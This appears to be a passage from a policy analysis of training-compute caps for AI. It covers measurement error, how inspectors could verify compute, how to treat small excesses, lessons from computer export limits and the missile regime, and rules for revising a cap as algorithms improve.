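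Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both results and would then average them. Their main text uses the geometric mean, but their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. This choice can determine whether a run is legal. If the two estimates are 8 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^23, so the run would exceed a cap of 10^24 only if the geometric mean were used.

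### Europe's 30 percent margin

The Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The 30 percent margin is there because a run's compute is hard to estimate before the run ends, and it does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

The annex on counting has no separate rule for small excesses. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. The whole range is under the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24.

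This is tolerable for a trigger, since the worst result is usually that some duties aren't applied to a model just above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave minor techniques out of their detailed records if those techniques together use less than 20 percent of the compute. But under a cap, a run recorded at 9 × 10^23 FLOP could actually have used 1.1 × 10^24.

### What an inspector could measure

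So far, regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check them. The table lists what an inspector could use to do so.

| Evidence | What it shows | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's records of the model and its data | Operations, by the architecture-based method | About 6 percent for Llama 3.1, but no limit if the records are false |
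| Cloud company's billing records | Number and type of chips, and hours of use | A threefold range if utilization is unknown, and sixfold if the inspector also can't tell 8-bit from 16-bit work |
| Electricity meters | Energy used, and so a rough number of chip-hours | At least as large as for billing records |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether the chips were training a model | Wrong about 5 percent of the time when operators cooperate |
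| Counters already in the chips | Operations performed | Potentially small, but the counters are not secure against tampering |

Estimating compute from electricity use shows how wide these ranges are. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling, that is 700 megawatt-hours. An inspector who knew only the energy figure would have to allow for utilization of 20 to 60 percent, so the total could be anywhere between 5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The inspector also could not tell from the meter whether the chips were training AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead to a false alarm.

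Even with a 5 percent error in classifying workloads, most of the jobs flagged as training runs can be something else if training runs are rare. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs, and the software misses 5 percent of the training runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other jobs. It will flag about 60 jobs, and about 50 of them will not be training runs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who are trying to mislead it. Billing records are incomplete because each cloud company sees only its own customers, and companies that own their chips have no such bills.

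Counters on chips could remove the need to guess utilization. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to police a treaty. Ansari reports an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would take another four years to become widespread.

Even a perfect meter would not measure the legal total, because it would count all the work on the chips. If the developer in the invented project had done everything on its own hardware, the meters would show 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the Commission's figure. An inspector would need the developer's records to decide which operations to subtract, and the developer would have a reason to label as much work as possible "failed experiments".

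Lying about compute is harder when inspectors can check both whether the chip-hours fit the declared model and whether the model performs suspiciously well for its declared compute. Erben and colleagues say that estimates more than ten times apart would be evidence of a breach, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, these methods are therefore much better at exposing a run of 10^25 than one of 1.2 × 10^24. A treaty with that cap could improve on them by placing inspectors in the data center from the start. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, so any legal run near their cap would already be under observation.

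### How far below the limit to aim

A developer who wants to obey a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to plan for less. Suppose the final count varies around the plan by a factor of 1.3 (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale). If the developer aims at 9 × 10^23, the limit is

ln(10 / 9) / ln(1.3) ≈ 0.40

standard deviations above the plan, and the run will exceed it about one time in three. Aiming at 6.5 × 10^23 puts the limit 1.64 standard deviations away and reduces the chance to one in twenty.

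A standard deviation of a factor of 1.3 is looser than the Commission's margin, because about a third of runs fall outside one standard deviation. For 95 percent of runs to fall within a factor of 1.3, the standard deviation would have to be a factor of about 1.14. The table compares the two.

| Planned compute | Chance of an excess, factor 1.3 | At least one excess in ten runs, factor 1.3 | Chance of an excess, factor 1.14 |
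|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 9 × 10^23 | 34% | 99% | 22% |
| 8 × 10^23 | 20% | 89% | 5% |
| 6.5 × 10^23 | 5% | 40% | Less than 0.1% |
| 5.4 × 10^23 | 1% | 9% | Less than 0.1% |

The third column assumes that the errors in the ten runs are independent. If a developer always overestimates how much room is left, for example because it uses the wrong utilization figure, its runs will tend to break the limit together.

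A training run lasts weeks or months, so the developer can keep a running count of compute and stop before reaching the cap, whereas nobody can adjust the yield of a nuclear test once the explosion begins. An honest developer should therefore rarely exceed the cap through bad luck in the main run. The total could still go over if the developer fine-tunes the model later, or if the inspector counts something the developer left out. Before the run starts, the parties can reduce both risks by agreeing on the counting rules and reserving compute for later work.

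### Three ways to treat a small excess

Under strict liability, any total above 10^24 FLOP is a violation, whatever the developer intended. The rule is simple, and it encourages careful developers to stay well below the limit. It also gives developers a reason to choose the estimation method that gives the lowest result and to resist inspections that might produce a higher one. With a spread of 1.3, if a country's developers carried out 20 runs aimed at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the country would commit about seven violations unintentionally.

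Uncertainty in the inspector's estimate also weakens strict liability. If that estimate has the same spread of 1.3 and the treaty requires 95 percent confidence to declare a violation, the inspector would need an estimate above 1.54 × 10^24. Developers who knew this could exceed the cap by a third and expect to avoid being found in violation most of the time.

An agreed tolerance, with consultation when a party uses it, would keep counting errors from becoming crises. For example, the parties might agree that a party exceeding the cap by up to 10 percent must explain and correct the excess but faces no penalty. As with the American and Soviet understanding about slight breaches, developers may treat 1.1 × 10^24 as the real cap if the agreement states the size of the tolerance, but leaving it undefined could lead to disputes.

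The harm from a tolerance depends on the safety margin. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 10 percent excess is equivalent to about one month of progress. That hardly matters if the cap is a tenth of the danger point, but it could matter if the cap is just below it. Repeated use is more worrying than a single excess, so the tolerance should cover only a small number of runs.

A declared planning limit leaves room for measurement error below the cap rather than above it. For example, an agreement with a cap of 10^24 FLOP could require developers to file plans for no more than 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and explain any total above that, but penalize them only if they exceed the cap. Developers could file these plans shortly before training, since Erben and colleagues expect them to have settled on their chips and training setup by the last two weeks before the main run.

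The sacrifice would be fairly small, because under the scaling law described earlier, training with 35 percent less compute raises the reducible part of a model's prediction error by about 7 percent. Developers would still press for a higher planning limit, and some would have a fair case. A developer whose totals vary by a factor of only 1.1 could plan for 8.5 × 10^23 and have only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding the cap.

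A planning limit that depends on accuracy gives developers a reason to measure well, but also a reason to claim more accuracy than they have. The limit could also become meaningless if developers file low plans and routinely explain the excess afterwards. Inspectors can check for both problems by comparing each developer's past plans with its final totals, and can lower the planning limit for any developer that regularly exceeds its plans.

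## Revising the number as technology changes

A compute cap can become ineffective even if developers count their compute accurately and comply with it. The closest technical precedent is the limit Western governments placed on the speed of exported computers. The United States raised its limit almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, then abandoned the unit of measurement. It later wrote a similar rule for AI chips and had to rewrite it after a year.

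### The speed of exported computers

During the Cold War, members of a committee called CoCom kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and the committee could block a member's exports. CoCom ended in 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each decides what to export, so one may sell what another has just refused to sell.

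*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for the US Congress, traces the limits, which were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, the American figures in the table are the levels above which exporters needed a license for countries such as China, Russia and India. The January 1996 date is when the Commerce Department issued the rule that carried out reforms President Clinton had announced the previous October. From 1999 on, the dates are when governments announced or agreed on each change.

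| Date | Limit | Whose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | United States |
| 1994 | 1,500 | United States |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others | United States |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others | United States |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | United States |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | United States |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | United States |
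| December 2002 | 190,000, up from 28,000 | Wassenaar (multilateral) |
| December 2005 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | Wassenaar (multilateral) |

Official texts confirm several of these values. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) contains the limit of 28,000, and *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the United States added Wassenaar's increase to its own regulations a year after the members agreed to it.

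The limit rose because ordinary computers kept getting faster. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the civilian limit of 1996 would have required licenses for many office machines. A computer of a given speed was still as useful to a weapons designer as before, but it had become easier to buy.

The government never properly assessed the security consequences of the 1996 increase. It based the decision on a Stanford University study that, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, lacked evidence that fast computers had become impossible to control and did not assess how countries of concern might use them for military purposes. The number of licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

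Congress then required the president to justify each increase in a report covering foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. An increase could take effect only six months after the report, a wait that Congress later cut to 60 days. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS shows how little this requirement achieved. An industry group had asked for a change, and the new limit matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. The president's report predicted that such servers would be widely available by early 2002 and listed ten companies. GAO checked with all ten and found that only Unisys was making one (*Export Controls*, 2002). The president's report barely covered military uses, although the law required it to address all of them. GAO found the 2006 justification incomplete too. Increases could take effect despite a poor justification because Congress had not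 given itself a vote on them.

The State Department made a reasonable case for the increase, arguing that the limit no longer restricted countries because they could reach the same speeds by linking cheap computers together. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine, and GAO pointed out that countries of concern had found such machines hard to build themselves.

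The United States also made this change without its partners' agreement. For most of 2002, its limit was almost seven times Wassenaar's. State Department officials worried that this would make the other members less willing to agree on other issues, but those members adopted the American limit in December. Japan had resisted more firmly in 1993, when the United States raised the limit the two countries had set in a separate agreement to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. Wassenaar's members needed consensus to change the list, but that rule couldn't keep the limit in place while each member was free to ignore it.

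### A new unit in 2006

By then the unit itself had become a poor measure of performance. MTOPS counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could now do very quickly for video and sound. This overstated their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The unit also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which the government considered more important for national security.

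The new formula counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies the rate by a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second) therefore works out at

0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector computer, and

0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 trillion for any other.

The 0.3 is a "rough approximation" of how the two kinds of computer compared in practice. Officials chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors had already reached that level. So the limit again followed what other countries could get, but the new unit let the government keep controlling machines those countries could not easily copy.

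Some of the conversions were less careful. For several lower limits, officials found a chip close to the old limit, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. One of these limits, 0.00001, is the rounded-up score of the Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. Officials also found an old 500 MTOPS figure elsewhere in the regulations that everyone had overlooked through several increases. An AI treaty that uses one threshold in several articles should define it once and refer back to it.

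Even with a better unit, Wassenaar raised the limit again in 2015, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records. But the change of unit shows that a revision clause needs to cover more than the number. If training compute stopped predicting ability, parties to a treaty that let them change only the 10^24 FLOP figure would be adjusting the wrong quantity.

### Chips designed to fit under the line

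On October 7, 2022, the United States unilaterally restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that met two conditions, one for processing speed and one for interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

The measure of speed is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For Nvidia's A100 this gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but met only one of the two conditions, so it was legal.

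A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the rule. According to the bureau's summary, the new version dropped bandwidth as a criterion and restricted chips that exceeded either the old speed threshold or a new one for "performance density", which is the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the change was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

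According to Export Compliance Daily, the strictest category includes chips with a density of 5.92 or more, and a second category extends down to 3.2 for chips with a speed score of at least 1,600. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a chip that scores 4,800 with three that score 1,600 each. If each has an area of 250 square millimeters, its density is 6.4 and the rule covers it. To fall outside both categories, each chip would have to be larger than 500 square millimeters, so the buyer would need three large, expensive chips to do the work of one. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the threshold.

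The first rule was weak because it applied only if two conditions were both met, so a designer could escape it by giving up whichever feature mattered less. A treaty that banned training runs only if they exceeded both a compute limit and a cluster size would have the same flaw.

The bureau could correct its mistake in a year because it issued both versions as interim final rules, which let an agency act first and consider public comments later. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress authorize the same procedure for compute thresholds. A treaty whose parties had to ratify each change would take much longer to revise.

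### The missile regime's 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms

Some limits need much less revision. In 1987 the seven largest industrial democracies created the voluntary Missile Technology Control Regime. Its members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or drone able to carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. A simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometers was about the shortest range that would matter strategically in a small region such as the Korean peninsula.

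Chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter, so in January 1993 the members extended the regime to missiles with a range of 300 kilometers, whatever their payload. They left the original limit unchanged and put missiles with lighter payloads in a second category, in which governments decide case by case.

The two numbers have lasted because the weight of a crude warhead hardly changes. Countries still designed missiles to fall just below them. Russia and India advertised their BrahMos cruise missile with a range of 290 kilometers, then extended it to more than 400 after India joined the regime in 2016. Like Wassenaar, the regime has had trouble keeping its largest member to the rules. It changes those rules by consensus. When the members would not relax them for large, slow drones, the United States announced in 2020 that it would do so by itself.

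AI has no equivalent of the warhead's weight, so a compute cap will not last as long. But negotiators could copy the second category. For example, if small biological models turned out to be dangerous, the parties could add a lower threshold for those models without changing the main cap.

### Lowering the cap to hold ability constant

Algorithmic progress loosens a fixed compute cap every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a cap that starts at *L* has to fall to

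*L* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years to keep the permitted ability the same. At a threefold yearly rate, a cap of 10^25 FLOP must fall to 10^25 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^24, after two years.

| Yearly progress | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^20 |

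A treaty could include this formula in its text, much as some wage agreements tie pay to inflation. Choosing the rate is difficult because estimates vary widely. If the parties assume a rate of 3 and the true rate is 10, the cap will be 11 times too high after two years, whereas a fixed cap would be 100 times too high. If the true rate is only 2, the indexed cap will be 2.25 times too low, and the parties will have given up some harmless models. An index with the wrong rate is therefore usually better than no index, provided that methods keep improving at all.

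If the cap were cut once a year, developers would hurry to start their largest runs in the last weeks before each cut, when the cap would be up to three times too high. Monthly cuts of about 9 percent would remove most of that incentive. The treaty would also have to specify which month's cap applies to a run that lasts several months, and the obvious choice is the month in which the run starts.

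An indexed cap can eventually fall too low to enforce. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would reach the five-year cap of 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP in 30 days, and inspectors probably could not find a cluster that small. Indexing can provide several years of protection, but after that the parties need restrictions on research or some other safeguard.

### More models above the line each year

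Meanwhile, companies would press for a higher threshold, because chips improve and budgets grow, so more developers can afford a run of any given size. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning estimate that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. For the end of 2028, they forecast 165 models above 10^25 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148), with each year adding more models than the year before. The pressure is greater at lower thresholds, which more models exceed. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025.

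Kumar and Manning start their forecast from the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a weighting they call subjective. They then assume that 40 percent of this compute goes to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and divide that share among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Their database includes only notable models, so the true number of models may be higher, especially well below the frontier. But some of the models they count will never come under European or American rules.

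For a trigger, the remedy is to raise the number or define it relative to the largest training run so far. The median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could plan its staff around. The 90 percent interval, however, runs from 6 to 35.

The drawback is that models stop being covered without becoming any safer. If the largest run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 10^26, and a new model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not face the duties that applied to an identical model a year earlier. A company could also free its rivals from regulation by training one enormous model.

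A relative limit works much worse as a cap. Suppose a treaty allowed each run to be at most twice as large as the largest before it. Five runs in a year, each at the limit, would raise the cap 32-fold. The parties could prevent this by raising the cap on a fixed schedule, but it would then rise at a time when better methods are a reason to lower it.

Companies subject to a fixed number soon find it too strict, while people who track what models can do find it too loose, and both are right. Export officials faced only the first complaint and responded by raising the limit. A regulator can do the same with a reporting threshold. Under a cap, however, the number of forbidden projects measures only what the world gives up by forbidding them, not whether they have become safe.

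### Who may change the number

The ways of revising a limit differ most in what happens when the parties fail to agree.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | The parties, by amending the treaty | Often years | The old number stays |
| Scheduled review | The parties, at set intervals | A year or more | The old number stays |
| Expiry date | The parties, by voting to renew | By the expiry date | The limit disappears |
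| Delegated power, as in the EU | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Months | The old number stays |
| Expert body | A panel that the parties appoint | Weeks or months | The old number stays, unless the panel's decision is binding |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The head of a technical body, then the United States and China | At once, for 30 days | The old number returns |
| Relative limit | Nobody, once the rule exists | Automatic | The limit rises with the largest run |
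| Indexed limit | Nobody, once the formula exists | Automatic | The limit keeps falling |

The EU's procedure is the most developed in force. The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a measure that fills in or updates details of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. Pistillo and colleagues note that the Commission can also add new benchmarks and indicators, so it could move away from compute if necessary. The revoked American order gave the Secretary of Commerce similar power over its threshold, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given it to a new state office.

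States would find it harder to delegate in this way. The Commission answers to lawmakers who can take the power back, and the number it sets only triggers duties. An international official with the power to lower a cap could outlaw a country's largest AI projects. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the EU procedure as a model for their expert panel, but do not explain why governments would accept the panel's decisions.

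Scheduled reviews are easier to accept, and they seem more likely to happen when the date is fixed. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study which found that American agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when the law set a clear interval. All the agencies said that reviews had led to better rules at least some of the time, especially where the science was changing. But a poor review can still satisfy the schedule. Computer export limits were reviewed many times, often poorly.

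An expiry date gives opponents of a cap an advantage. The parties could reverse that advantage by having the cap fall to a lower number on that date unless they vote to keep the current number. Countries that wanted a looser cap would then have the strongest reason to come to the meeting with evidence.

### Whether loosening should take more votes

Supporters of a strict cap want a higher bar for raising it than for lowering it, since states can loosen a cap later but cannot undo a catastrophe. They can also cite the export limits, which GAO found were revised seven times from 1993 to January 2002, rising nearly a thousandfold in total. Companies that would profit from an increase were organized and wrote letters, while the people who might have suffered from a better-designed foreign weapon had no such organization.

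Opponents reply that governments will hesitate to tighten a cap if they know they cannot easily undo it, so a higher bar for raising it could also prevent cuts. The higher bar would also let a minority keep a bad number in place. Countries with no large AI companies might block an increase just to hold back the leading countries. A leading country that was blocked might withdraw from the treaty or, as the United States did in 2002, apply its own number.

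Requiring more votes to raise a limit blocks more dangerous increases, but also more safe ones. Suppose a council has nine members, and each judges correctly 70 percent of the time whether an increase would be safe. If five votes are enough, the council approves a dangerous increase 10 percent of the time and a safe one 90 percent of the time. If it takes seven, those rates fall to 0.4 percent and 46 percent. The seven-vote rule makes sense for someone who fears catastrophe, but not for someone who expects ordinary accidents. The calculation assumes that members judge independently, which governments with shared interests would not do.

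Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, approves it by consensus. Either country can therefore stop the other from raising the cap, as supporters want, but it can also end an emergency cut after 30 days by withholding approval, even if the evidence for the cut is sound.

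Leaving a compute cap unchanged also loosens the limit, because better methods get more ability from the same compute. If methods improve threefold a year, leaving the cap alone for two years has the same effect on permitted ability as raising it ninefold, but requires no vote. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this with its ban on research. In a treaty without such a ban, permitted ability would keep rising even if the cap were made harder to raise.

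The parties could instead apply the higher voting threshold to increases in AI ability. The cap would fall each year by an agreed formula unless a two-thirds vote stopped it, much as Reagan's negotiators proposed for the second cut in CFCs. Governments that thought the formula too strict could stop the fall only by persuading enough of the others. In return for accepting this rule, they would probably ask for something such as a floor below which the cap could not fall without a new agreement.
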